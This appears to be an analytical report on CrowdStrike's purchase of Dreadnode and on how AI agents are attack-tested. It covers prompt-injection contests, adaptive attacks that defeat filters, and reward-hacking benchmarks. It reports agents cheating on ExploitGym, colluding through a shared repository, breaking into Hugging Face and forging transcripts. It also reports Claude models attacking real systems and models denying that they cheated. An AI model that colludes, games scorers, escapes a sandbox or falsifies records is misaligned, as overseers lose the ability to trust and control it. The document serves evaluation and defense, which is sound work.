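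Laboratories' system cards, which describe the tests of a new model, have the same problem. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a failure rate of 0.8% on one test, down from 25% for Claude Opus 4.5. In another test, where the testers supplied the start of the session, Mythos Preview still acted destructively in 18–25% of cases, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. Both results show progress, but someone who saw only the 0.8% would think reckless behavior was almost solved.

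### Public contests in attacking agents

Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs public contests in which people attack anonymous models for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by AISI and several AI laboratories. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800. They attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, each with imitation tools and rules for the agent to follow. For example, a contestant might try to get a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. Automated judges scored the attacks, and government experts reviewed appeals.

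Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. Every model failed at least once on each forbidden behavior. The paper's average success rate is higher, at 12.7%, because it is calculated per user session, and a session could include several attempts. By that measure, instructions hidden in outside material worked 27.1% of the time and direct messages 5.7%. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. If the invoice agent behaved like these agents, a stranger's email would be more dangerous than a dishonest employee's request.

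The contest also showed that old attacks can be useful. The researchers selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. One attack per behavior broke 20–60% of the behaviors, depending on the model, and ten attacks broke nearly 100% on most models. These rates are higher because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked, but the attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. A tester with a good library of past attacks can therefore find many faults in an unfamiliar model quickly.

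Gray Swan's next large contest on agents was harder to win because most attacks had to make the agent do something harmful and also hide it in its final reply. In the invoice example, the agent would have to pay the thief and then tell the employee that everything was in order. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models over three weeks and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2% of the time. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

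The contestants had advantages that most criminals lack. They could read the conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew which tool call to aim for. But they had only one turn, so they couldn't build trust over several emails. The rate also counts as failures all the attempts that contestants chose not to submit for judging. Of the 67,634 attacks they did submit, 12.8% succeeded.

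Contestants succeeded at a fairly steady rate throughout the contest. If they had been using up a small stock of weaknesses, the rate should have fallen. New scenarios added during the contest may have helped sustain the rate, but there was little sign that contestants were running out of ideas.

The similarity of the totals, 3.4% and 3.2%, doesn't show that models had not improved, because the tasks and the rules for success were different. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that skilled contestants in 2024 could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day, and that laboratories have since made their models much more robust. The laboratories are his customers, so he has some reason to praise them, but his company also publishes unflattering results. Gray Swan's *Frontier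 Hazard Tracker* gives success rates per attempt from the company's November 2026 contest of 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A firm could reduce its risk more by choosing the first of these models over the second than by adding Spotlighting to either.

After a contest, Gray Swan shares the attacks with the models' developers. It has also used such attacks to train Shade, an automated attacker. Reflection AI used Shade to test its own model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The same report lists six rounds of the prompt injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026, so the attacks are fairly recent.

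### Attackers who adapt to the defense

A defense that does very well against known attacks can still fail almost completely against someone who studies it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses, most of which had let through almost no attacks in their original tests. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose an attack method to suit each defense and ran it with a large computing budget. Their main methods used the trial-and-error cycle described earlier. They also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

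The table shows the results for eight defenses against prompt injection.

| Defense | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text in the model's input | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside material | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filters that look for attacks | Above 90% |
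| PIGuard | A separate filter | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

On a fixed set of attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The success rate was 8–22% in the November 2026 tests of Spotlighting described above, which used different models and attacks, so no single percentage can accurately describe how much protection a defense gives.

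These rates are not comparable with the contest's 3%, because they measure how often a long search ended in a working attack, while the contest rate measures single attempts. In the searches against filters, the program also received the filter's confidence score after each try, which helped the search. A criminal who emails the invoice firm normally gets no such score, but he might obtain one by buying the same filter or by building a copy, as Dreadnode's founders did with Proofpoint's filter.

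People were still better attackers than software in 2025. On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human contestants 100%, which means the search missed attacks that existed. This compares one program with the combined efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical expert would beat the program.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes attack software that still gets prompt injections past the strongest models. It runs a swarm of AI agents that share notes as they search for attacks. Siren, an older open-source attacker, rarely succeeded even against the previous generation of models. The swarm was less successful when it ran on weaker models, so the threat should grow as the models available to criminals improve.

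### What a fixed library can and cannot show

When a product tests an agent with a library of more than 100 attack methods, a successful attack should count for much more than a failure of every attack. A success shows that the agent has a fault, however old the attack is. If every attack fails, the test shows only that the agent resists those attacks at that level of effort. Most of the defenses in the 2025 study had passed that kind of test before the researchers broke them.

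Dreadnode's software adapts its attacks, which makes it a better test than a fixed list of prompts. But Nasr and colleagues also criticize tests that run general-purpose search methods, such as GCG and Tree of Attacks with Pruning, on a small budget. Dreadnode offers both methods, and its default limit of 15 rounds is small. A customer who relies on a particular filter should ask for attacks designed to get past it and pay for a longer search.

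The study also weakens the case for using test results as training examples. MetaSecAlign's developers trained their model on attacks, and it learned to resist similar attacks but little else. Earlier work on image classifiers suggests that a better method is to keep generating new attacks against the model during training. This costs more than adding emails that succeeded in earlier tests to a training set.

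Filters still have some value, and Nasr and colleagues recommend them as one layer of defense against unsophisticated attackers. Most criminals who send fake invoices probably won't spend days of computing time attacking one small firm. They might spend it on beating a filter that protects thousands of firms, because one email that gets through could be used to defraud many of them.

All 12 defenses tried either to detect attacks or to make the model resist them, and none limited what an agent is allowed to do. The payment rule suggested earlier for the invoice firm does set such a limit, so it works even if an attacker fully controls the model's output. This is the best reason to use test results to decide which permissions to remove, and only then to tune a filter.

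### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

All of these tests assume an outside attacker. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had attacked or misled the agents. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote it.

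OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a flag. Some tasks were impossible by mistake because the flaw could not be exploited, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Each agent was supposed to be isolated, but they all installed software from the same internal repository, Artifactory, and one agent found a way to leave messages there. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

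Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. They didn't submit these flags, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way. As METR understands it, no such check existed. About 700 agents then joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

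A library of jailbreaks and prompt injections would not have revealed this danger, since the agents weren't following a stranger's instructions. A test with deliberately impossible tasks might have, and Anthropic had already included one for coding agents in its 2025 system card. OpenAI would also have needed to run many agents at once with access to the same repository, because an agent tested alone could have cheated but could not have recruited 700 others.

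It would also have been useful for human testers or hacking agents to run an ordinary attack on the test environment itself, checking whether one isolated agent could reach another through Artifactory. They might have missed the previously unknown flaw that let the agents out, but the message board needed only the permissions every agent had for installing software.

There had also been warnings. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes agents using Artifactory to communicate in May and compromising it in early July, which led to an outage. By then, the agents' behavior was enough to reveal the problem without a cleverer attack. OpenAI needed to treat that behavior as a failed test and fix the cause before running tens of thousands more.

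### Claude on real websites

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, Anthropic reported incidents of its own in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by finding a way around a restriction when it should have stopped.

Some related incidents from the summer had a simpler cause. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test to the real internet. The models were also running without the safeguards against hacking that released products have. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

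An engineer could have prevented the summer incidents by trying to open an outside web page from the test computer before starting the test. This takes a minute and involves no AI. The behavior in the October report calls for a different test, in which an agent gets a task it can complete only by breaking a restriction. The tester runs this test on a copy of a website and counts how often the agent stops and asks for help.

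The invoice firm could run a similar test without a malicious email. It could send its agent a legitimate $9,000 invoice, due today, while the manager who has to approve it is away. The agent should wait or report the problem, but it might split the invoice into two payments below the $5,000 limit. A fixed check could detect the split payments in the log, so the firm could use much of the same testing software, but someone has to think of the situation first.

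Real incidents are a good source of such situations. Anthropic's alignment researchers collect cases in which agents alter records or hide changes to code, so that developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. After the summer incidents, Anthropic also built a monitor that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch, by contrast, requires an administrator to act.

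### Measuring how often agents cheat

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scorer without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each version. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

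GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences among the lowest rates mean little, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be chance.

This test resembles the July incident much more closely than any prompt injection test does, but it can't show how likely another such incident is. Its scenarios are ordinary tasks, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working together on a hacking benchmark, many of them with no honest way to succeed. Even a low rate of cheating matters when there are many agents. If 10,000 agents each had a 0.8% probability of cheating, about 80 would cheat, and it took only one to set up the message board.

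AISI's results are compatible with Gray Swan's, although they look worse at first. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks, that it caught all five cheating, and that most denied it when asked. A model that cheats in one run out of a hundred will still be caught if the tester runs it often enough, and hacking tasks probably offer more opportunities to cheat than office work does.

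A low rate of cheating is also a poor guide to how well a model resists attackers, so a buyer has to look at tests of both. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places for honesty, but Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against prompt injection. Faisal reports a figure of 94.3% over 15 attempts for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which is probably the chance of at least one success.

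### Results that go out of date

Test results apply only to the version of an agent that was tested, and versions can differ widely. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, while the Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. The newer models did better in both cases, but a company can't assume that every update will be an improvement. Zou and colleagues found that o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different resistance to attack.

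The attacks go out of date too. Dziemian and colleagues argue that fixed security tests age faster than most benchmarks because attackers and defenders both keep changing, so they repeat the contest with new scenarios and models.

Automation makes frequent retesting practical. A firm can't hire people to attack its agent every time its supplier updates the model, but it can schedule a program to do so overnight. The firm still has to know about the update, because if the supplier changes the model without notice, the latest test results will be for the old version of the agent.

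### Models that recognize a test

An agent might also behave well in a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. The invoice firm's test copy might have suppliers with obviously invented names, a bank that accepts every payment and a mailbox with nothing older than a week. An agent that refuses to follow a malicious email's instructions in the test might still follow them in real use.

Training can produce a similar problem without any such clues. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game tests of alignment, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. As one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, Cotra had seen agents devote enormous effort to a scorer. Those agents also looked for ways to edit their own transcripts, and METR found small-scale forgeries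 in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so a tester who relied on the transcripts alone would have had a partly false record.

A model can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. The Claude models that reached the internet had been told that they were in a simulation, and they attacked real systems. The test may have made them look more dangerous than they are in ordinary use, or it may have shown what they would do whenever someone persuaded them that nothing was real, which a criminal could try to do.

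Testers have several ways to reduce the problem. The invoice firm could build its test from last year's real emails, with the attacks mixed among honest invoices, and keep the log on a computer that the agent can't reach. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. A company can also compare the agent's behavior in tests with its behavior at work. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of Mythos Preview's outputs. If an agent breaks rules much more often at work than in tests, the tests are probably too easy to recognize. The comparison fails if the monitor misses the same behavior that the test missed.

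### Selling both the test and the defense

Once CrowdStrike owns Dreadnode, it will sell both the attacks that test an agent and the filters that protect it. It will then have a reason to report good results for customers who use Falcon Guardian. If a customer hasn't bought Guardian yet, CrowdStrike will have a reason to report many serious faults, because they help sell a defense. A vendor can change the result without lying by choosing the attacks, the number of attempts or what counts as a success, as the conflicting rates from Dreadnode's Llama Scout case study illustrate.

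Few testers are free of such interests. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the $300,000 in prizes in Gray Swan's October 2026 contest. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that wanting companies to stay willing to invite investigators affected some of its judgment calls, but it stands by its conclusions.

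In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports wider doubts about how independent AI safety evaluators are and how good their science is. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators will lead to meaningful oversight.

A reasonable defense of the combined business is that CrowdStrike knows how its own filters work, so it could design attacks against them that an outsider would take much longer to find. CrowdStrike also has a lot to lose if a customer's agent passes its test and then gives away the customer's money. But that risk discourages only false assurances that someone later exposes, and a customer whose agent nobody has attacked yet will not know whether the test was any good.

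Dreadnode's customers have better evidence than readers of a public ranking, because the attacks run against their own agents and leave a log. A customer can choose the attacks' goals, insist on fixed checks where possible and count the successful ones itself. It can also hire one of CrowdStrike's competitors once a year to attack the same agent without seeing CrowdStrike's results. If the competitor finds a serious fault within a day that CrowdStrike's test missed, the customer should ask why.

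## Why CrowdStrike wanted Dreadnode

CrowdStrike says it is buying Dreadnode because customers need automated tests of their AI agents before deploying them. This is probably the main reason, since Falcon had no such product. But CrowdStrike could probably have built one for less than the reported $95 million, so it likely had other reasons too. The most likely are gaining Dreadnode's staff and saving time, followed by getting material to train its own security models. Competition may have added pressure, but the evidence for that is weaker.

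### The missing product

CrowdStrike began selling AI Red Team Services in 2024. Its experts attack a customer's AI systems and report the weaknesses. CrowdStrike's later purchases mostly added ways to protect systems already in use.

The most relevant acquisition was Pangea, which CrowdStrike agreed to buy in September 2025. Press reports put the price at $260 million (Particle News, *crowdstrike launches threat ai unveils agentic platform and plans pangea acquisition*). CrowdStrike used the deal to enter a market it calls AI detection and response (Constellation Research, *CrowdStrike acquires Pangea, builds out its security AI agent portfolio*, 2025). The resulting product, Falcon AI Detection and Response, was the predecessor of Falcon Guardian.

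In January 2026, CrowdStrike agreed to buy two more companies, SGNL and Seraphic. SGNL's software controls what people, programs and AI agents can access. CrowdStrike (2026) says Seraphic turns "any browser into a secure enterprise browser". In July, CrowdStrike said it planned to buy the intellectual property of XM Cyber, whose software maps the routes an attacker could take through a company's network.

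| Date | Product or purchase | What it covers | Attacks AI agents before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI Red Team Services | Weaknesses in a customer's AI systems | Yes, using human experts |
| September 2025 | Pangea | Prompts, responses and agent activity | No |
| January 2026 | SGNL | Access to company resources | No |
| January 2026 | Seraphic | Browsers | No |
| July 2026 | XM Cyber's intellectual property | Attack routes through a network | No |
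| November 2026 | Agentic Adversary Emulation | A customer's whole organization | No, it looks for routes to important assets |
| November 2026 | Dreadnode | AI models, applications and agents | Yes, using software |

Experts can find faults that software misses, but they can't test many agents. If a team of experts needed a week for each of the 18,000 agents at the customer mentioned earlier, the work would take 346 years. Automated tests that took three hours each, like Dreadnode's test of Llama Scout, could cover all of them in about 23 days if 100 ran at once. Few of those agents would be worth a full test, and real tests might take much longer, but software would still be far faster.

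The product explanation therefore fits CrowdStrike's record well. CrowdStrike could already filter an agent's input and control its access, and by November it had software for attacking networks, but it had no automated way to test whether a malicious email would get a customer's agent to misuse a tool.

### Building or buying

CrowdStrike could have built its own product, so the lack of one doesn't by itself explain the acquisition. Researchers have published many of the attacks in Dreadnode's catalog, and Dreadnode gives away some of its tools. Employing 40 engineers at $400,000 each would cost roughly $16 million a year, so the reported price would pay for them for nearly six years.

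CrowdStrike would have had to find those engineers first, while its customers waited. It expects to offer Dreadnode's technology by the end of January 2027, less than three months after announcing the deal. A new team would probably have needed at least a year to reach the same point. Models and attacks change so quickly that a year's delay could cost a company of CrowdStrike's size tens of millions of dollars.

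The purchase would also pay for itself in roughly three years, not counting the cost of running the product, if it raised CrowdStrike's annual recurring revenue by just 0.5%, or about $31 million. Some of that revenue could come from other products, since a customer whose agent fails a test has a reason to buy a filter. That incentive is the commercial side of the conflict of interest described earlier.

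CrowdStrike could also have moved quickly by licensing Dreadnode's software, but it would then have depended on a supplier that a competitor could buy, and Dreadnode's staff would not have joined CrowdStrike's laboratory.

### What CrowdStrike's threat reports show about demand

CrowdStrike has published evidence that criminals and governments attack AI systems, but it sells protection against those attacks, so it has a reason to emphasize them. More importantly, Dreadnode's software would not have stopped most of the attacks CrowdStrike describes.

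CrowdStrike's 2026 Threat Hunting Report, released on 3 August, covers the 12 months to the end of June. Earlier editions counted only break-ins in which a person was typing commands. The new one also includes automated attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). CrowdStrike says this gives a more accurate picture, but a rise in the total since the previous edition could come from the new counting method.

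One of the report's main examples is a case of "LLMjacking", in which an attacker uses a company's access to a language model without permission. In May, an attacker took over an account at a cloud provider, gave it administrator rights and filled in the form needed to unlock the provider's models. The attacker then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider slowed them down. CrowdStrike (2026) mentions large financial and operational effects. Better control of accounts, which is closer to SGNL's business, might have prevented this theft of computing service, but testing an agent with malicious emails would not have.

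CrowdStrike (2026) also reports that attackers linked to North Korea poisoned 131 trusted packages used with AI frameworks. A company that installs such a package may run the attacker's code before its agent reads any messages. Dreadnode's free file-checking tool, Dyana, might catch some of these packages, but CrowdStrike is buying Dreadnode mainly for its attack testing.

A third example is closer to Dreadnode's work, which includes testing MCP servers. A CrowdStrike honeypot, a decoy system set up to attract attackers, captured an attack that carried settings for a malicious MCP server. The server would have read the settings of another running program, which often include passwords, and sent data to the attacker. But this was a single attack on a decoy, so it is weak evidence of how often companies face the same thing.

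The report's percentage is even less informative. Techniques for gaining access to AI models made up 16% of the techniques CrowdStrike observed from ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. Because the catalog covers only attacks on AI, the percentage doesn't show how many of them CrowdStrike saw.

The best evidence of demand for Dreadnode's product comes from another CrowdStrike report, published in February, which found that attackers had injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organizations (CrowdStrike, 2026). Dreadnode's software is designed to find agents that follow such prompts. Attacks on that many organizations show that the threat is real, but a company would also want to know how many of the attacks worked and how much the victims lost.

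CrowdStrike can sell a test before many attacks have happened, because its customers may be buying protection against what they expect next year. *Autonomous red teaming debuts at CrowdStrike Fal.Con* (Villamil, 2026) quotes a similar view from Krista Case, an analyst at theCUBE Research, about the autonomous attacks Kurtz described in his September keynote. She called his account a wake-up call, even though such attacks were not yet happening at scale.

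### SafeMind, Red Tempest and Blue Solano

CrowdStrike launched SafeMind, a system it developed with the chipmaker Nvidia, on 1 September 2026, nine weeks before it announced the Dreadnode deal. SafeMind has two models, Red Tempest for attack and Blue Solano for defense. They run in software called harnesses, which give them tools and pass them the results. The harnesses can also run models from other companies.

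The two models started from Nvidia's freely available Nemotron family. CrowdStrike then trained them on its own data, according to *CrowdStrike builds security frontier models with Nvidia and opens an AI lab* (Riley, 2026). The data included activity recorded by Falcon sensors, reports on known attackers, CrowdStrike analysts' notes on confirmed detections, and material from 15 years of helping companies respond to break-ins.

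Red Tempest practices on a digital twin, a simulated copy of a customer's computers and network. For example, it might take over an employee's laptop, find a stored password and use it to reach the payroll database. Blue Solano might then remove the password or block the laptop from connecting to the database, and Red Tempest would try again. Villamil reports that the cycle continues until no attack routes remain.

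In practice, that must mean until Red Tempest can't find any more. A stronger attacker might still find one, as happened with Zero Energy. The copy may also differ from the real network, for example if an employee connected a new computer last week.

Training two models against each other has a further weakness. Blue Solano may become very good at stopping the attacks Red Tempest uses most but stay poor at stopping others. The training also does little to teach Red Tempest attacks that Blue Solano already blocks, even if they would work elsewhere. Attacks from an outside source would help with both problems, which is one reason Dreadnode might be useful.

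CrowdStrike claims that SafeMind detected 29% more than leading general models and freely available ones, fixed problems six times faster and cut costs by 99%. Riley points out that CrowdStrike neither named the competing models nor described its method in the announcement. It is also unclear whether 29% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If another model detected 60% of attacks, SafeMind might have detected 77% in the first case or 89% in the second. The figure also means little without a false alarm rate, because a model can detect every attack by flagging everything.

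Agentic Adversary Emulation turns part of this system into a service. Customers can get early access through partners in Project QuiltWorks, a program CrowdStrike started in April to deal with software flaws that AI discovers. Shipley, the product chief, told reporters that the service does not depend on new kinds of attack. According to Alspach, the change is in "the speed and scale" of attacks, and the weaknesses are "preventable gaps". If so, Red Tempest mainly has to combine known techniques quickly, and a large supply of practice networks should help it learn to do that.

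### What Dreadnode could teach these models

Kurtz told the Barcelona conference that what Dreadnode's platform learns "will make SafeMind's model even stronger". This is the best evidence for the training explanation, but it is one sentence from a keynote. He did not say which data CrowdStrike would use or which of the two models would benefit.

Dreadnode's Worlds software seems the most useful source for Red Tempest. CrowdStrike's own records are realistic because they come from real networks, but they mostly show what defenders could observe. A sensor might record that someone used a stolen password, but not what else the attacker considered trying. In an artificial network, a model can try all of those options, and the software can reward the ones that work. Worlds can also generate a new network for each attempt, so the model can't just memorize the route.

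However, Red Tempest already practices in digital twins, so Worlds would partly duplicate something CrowdStrike has. The main advantage of Worlds is probably that it can produce many different networks without using customer data. It is still unclear whether practice on these networks transfers to real ones.

Crucible's records are a poorer match for Red Tempest because they show people attacking AI applications rather than networks. They are also fairly old, and most of the attacks failed. They could still help CrowdStrike train a filter to recognize malicious prompts, or train a new model that attacks AI agents.

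Results from customers' tests would be more valuable because they involve current agents and real tools. Kurtz's remark seems to refer to these results, since he was describing what the software learns as it runs. They are also the most sensitive, because a thief could use a successful attack on the invoice agent to steal from that firm until someone fixes the flaw. If CrowdStrike trained Red Tempest on the attack, the model might reproduce it in a test for another customer. Customers should therefore ask, before signing a contract, whether CrowdStrike will train on their results and whether they can refuse.

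Dreadnode could also help SafeMind by attacking it, though Kurtz did not mention this. A model that investigates break-ins has to read text written by criminals, including emails, file names and program code. Any of these could contain a prompt injection telling Blue Solano that the activity is harmless. One Nemotron model did poorly in the Gray Swan contest described earlier. CrowdStrike builds on the same family, so it has good reason to employ specialists in attacking AI systems, even though its version may have started from a different Nemotron model and may be much more resistant after further training.

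### Staff for the Cyber Superintelligence Lab

Dreadnode's team is to join the Cyber Superintelligence Lab, the research group that built SafeMind. CrowdStrike announced the lab on the same day as the models. Bartley Richardson, CrowdStrike's chief AI and autonomous systems officer, said the lab's work includes training models, aligning them with reinforcement learning and building harnesses. He said its mission was to "disproportionately bias the advantage towards the defender" (Villamil, 2026, *Cyber superintelligence lab aims to tilt AI edge to defenders*).

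The lab aims to turn security researchers' knowledge into AI systems that can explore far more possibilities than a human team. This requires people who understand both attacks and machine learning. Dreadnode's founders have worked in both fields since about 2019, and its staff have built attacking agents, practice networks and a system for grading an agent's conduct.

Richardson's views on development also match Dreadnode's strengths. He argues that companies should first measure whether an AI system gives correct answers, and only then make it cheap and fast. "I can give you wrong answers real fast," he said. The lab also plans to publish benchmarks. Much of Dreadnode's published research consists of benchmarks and other measurements, so its staff could start immediately, though they would need to check their calculations more carefully because some of the papers described earlier contain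 arithmetic errors.

In September, Kurtz said that countries used to have the best attackers because offensive capability was scarce, but that "the scarcity is over". *George Kurtz's 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (Alspach, 2026) quotes him as saying that every attacker now has the capabilities of a nation-state. This argument seems to weaken the case for paying $95 million for a team of attackers, if anyone can get expert attacks by writing a prompt.

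The two positions are compatible if using an attacking model is much easier than building and testing one. A criminal needs only one attack that works, while CrowdStrike needs to know what share of attacks its models miss, why they miss them and whether the latest training helped. AI agents can do some of this work, but people still have to decide what to measure and notice when a result is wrong. Kurtz was also trying to sell his audience SafeMind, so "every attacker" is probably an exaggeration.

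The deal includes stock that recipients will get over time, but such terms are common, so they are only weak evidence that CrowdStrike wanted Dreadnode for its staff. If most of the senior researchers left within a year, CrowdStrike would keep the software but lose much of what made the purchase attractive to the lab.

Moving the team into a research lab could also weaken the product. Someone has to add new attacks to Dreadnode's platform, connect it to new agents and help customers interpret their results. If the team's best people improve Red Tempest instead, the platform's attacks may become outdated. CrowdStrike can avoid this by hiring more staff or using its models to write new attacks, but it has not explained how it will divide the work.

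### Competition

Large security companies compete partly on how many of a customer's needs one platform can meet. If a platform lacks a feature, a rival can sell it to the customer and then offer to replace other products too. CrowdStrike announced at least seven planned purchases between September 2025 and November 2026, from Pangea to Zscaler, counting XM Cyber's intellectual property. A company that buys this often may make an acquisition simply to get a useful product at a modest price.

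CrowdStrike may also have wanted to keep Dreadnode away from a competitor, but this is only an inference. Otto, Deutscher and Alspach do not mention another bidder or a customer that CrowdStrike lost because it could not test agents. A rival bid would make this explanation much stronger, but companies often keep such bids secret.

In public, Kurtz focuses more on the AI laboratories than on other security companies. He says the best AI was built for everyone except defenders, and cites the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to Kurtz, when Hugging Face asked an AI model to help analyze the attack, the model refused because of the guardrails that stop it from writing attacks. SafeMind is CrowdStrike's answer to this problem, and Dreadnode would strengthen it.

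The laboratories are also CrowdStrike's suppliers, since SafeMind's harnesses can run their models. They could become competitors in testing if they include their own attack tests with the agents they sell. An independent tester has an advantage because customers may not trust a laboratory to grade its own model. CrowdStrike can claim that independence when it tests the laboratories' models, but not when it tests its own filters.

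Dreadnode may lose some business by giving up its independence. It has said it works closely with companies building the most advanced models. Those companies might hesitate to share the weaknesses of their unreleased models with a company that sells competing models for security work, and other security vendors would have even more reason to choose a different supplier. CrowdStrike presumably thinks sales to its own customers will more than make up for the lost business.

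### Why CrowdStrike bought Fiddler at the same time

Dreadnode attacks agents before release. According to CrowdStrike (2026), Fiddler will let companies prove afterwards that an agent kept to its task. CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian already monitors for attacks, so buying Dreadnode and Fiddler extends its products to the stages before and after that monitoring.

Fiddler and Dreadnode could also improve each other. Fiddler's records of real invoices would help a tester write more convincing malicious invoices. Dreadnode's attacks would show whether Fiddler's records contain enough detail to trace a theft back to the email that caused it. CrowdStrike has not announced either use, but both would be hard to arrange between separate suppliers that do not share data.

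Kurtz presents the deals as part of a move from security, which keeps attackers out, to safety, which lets a company use AI with a person in control. Otto reports that Kurtz calls safety "the bigger opportunity". This widens the market considerably, because a company whose agents have never been attacked may still have to explain an agent's mistake to its board, such as a payment to the wrong supplier.

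That wider market may help explain why CrowdStrike is reportedly paying about four times as much for Fiddler as for Dreadnode. An agent needs monitoring whenever it works but attack testing only occasionally. If the invoice agent makes 1,000 payments a month and calls its model ten times for each, Fiddler would record 120,000 calls a year. If the firm ran a 2,000-query test after each of six updates in that year, Dreadnode would send 12,000 queries. A vendor that charged the same amount per call or query would earn ten times as much from monitoring.

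Pangea fits this pattern. Its filters also run whenever an agent is running, and CrowdStrike reportedly paid almost three times as much for it as for Dreadnode. With Dreadnode's technology as part of Guardian, CrowdStrike may also find it harder to charge separately for it than for Falcon Observe.

Differences in revenue, staff numbers or investors' demands could explain the price gap just as well. Without Dreadnode's revenue, it is impossible to tell whether CrowdStrike paid more generously for one company than for the other. The prices are also a poor guide to which technology prevents more harm. If one attack test leads the invoice firm to stop its agent from editing the supplier list, that change could prevent more theft than years of detailed records.
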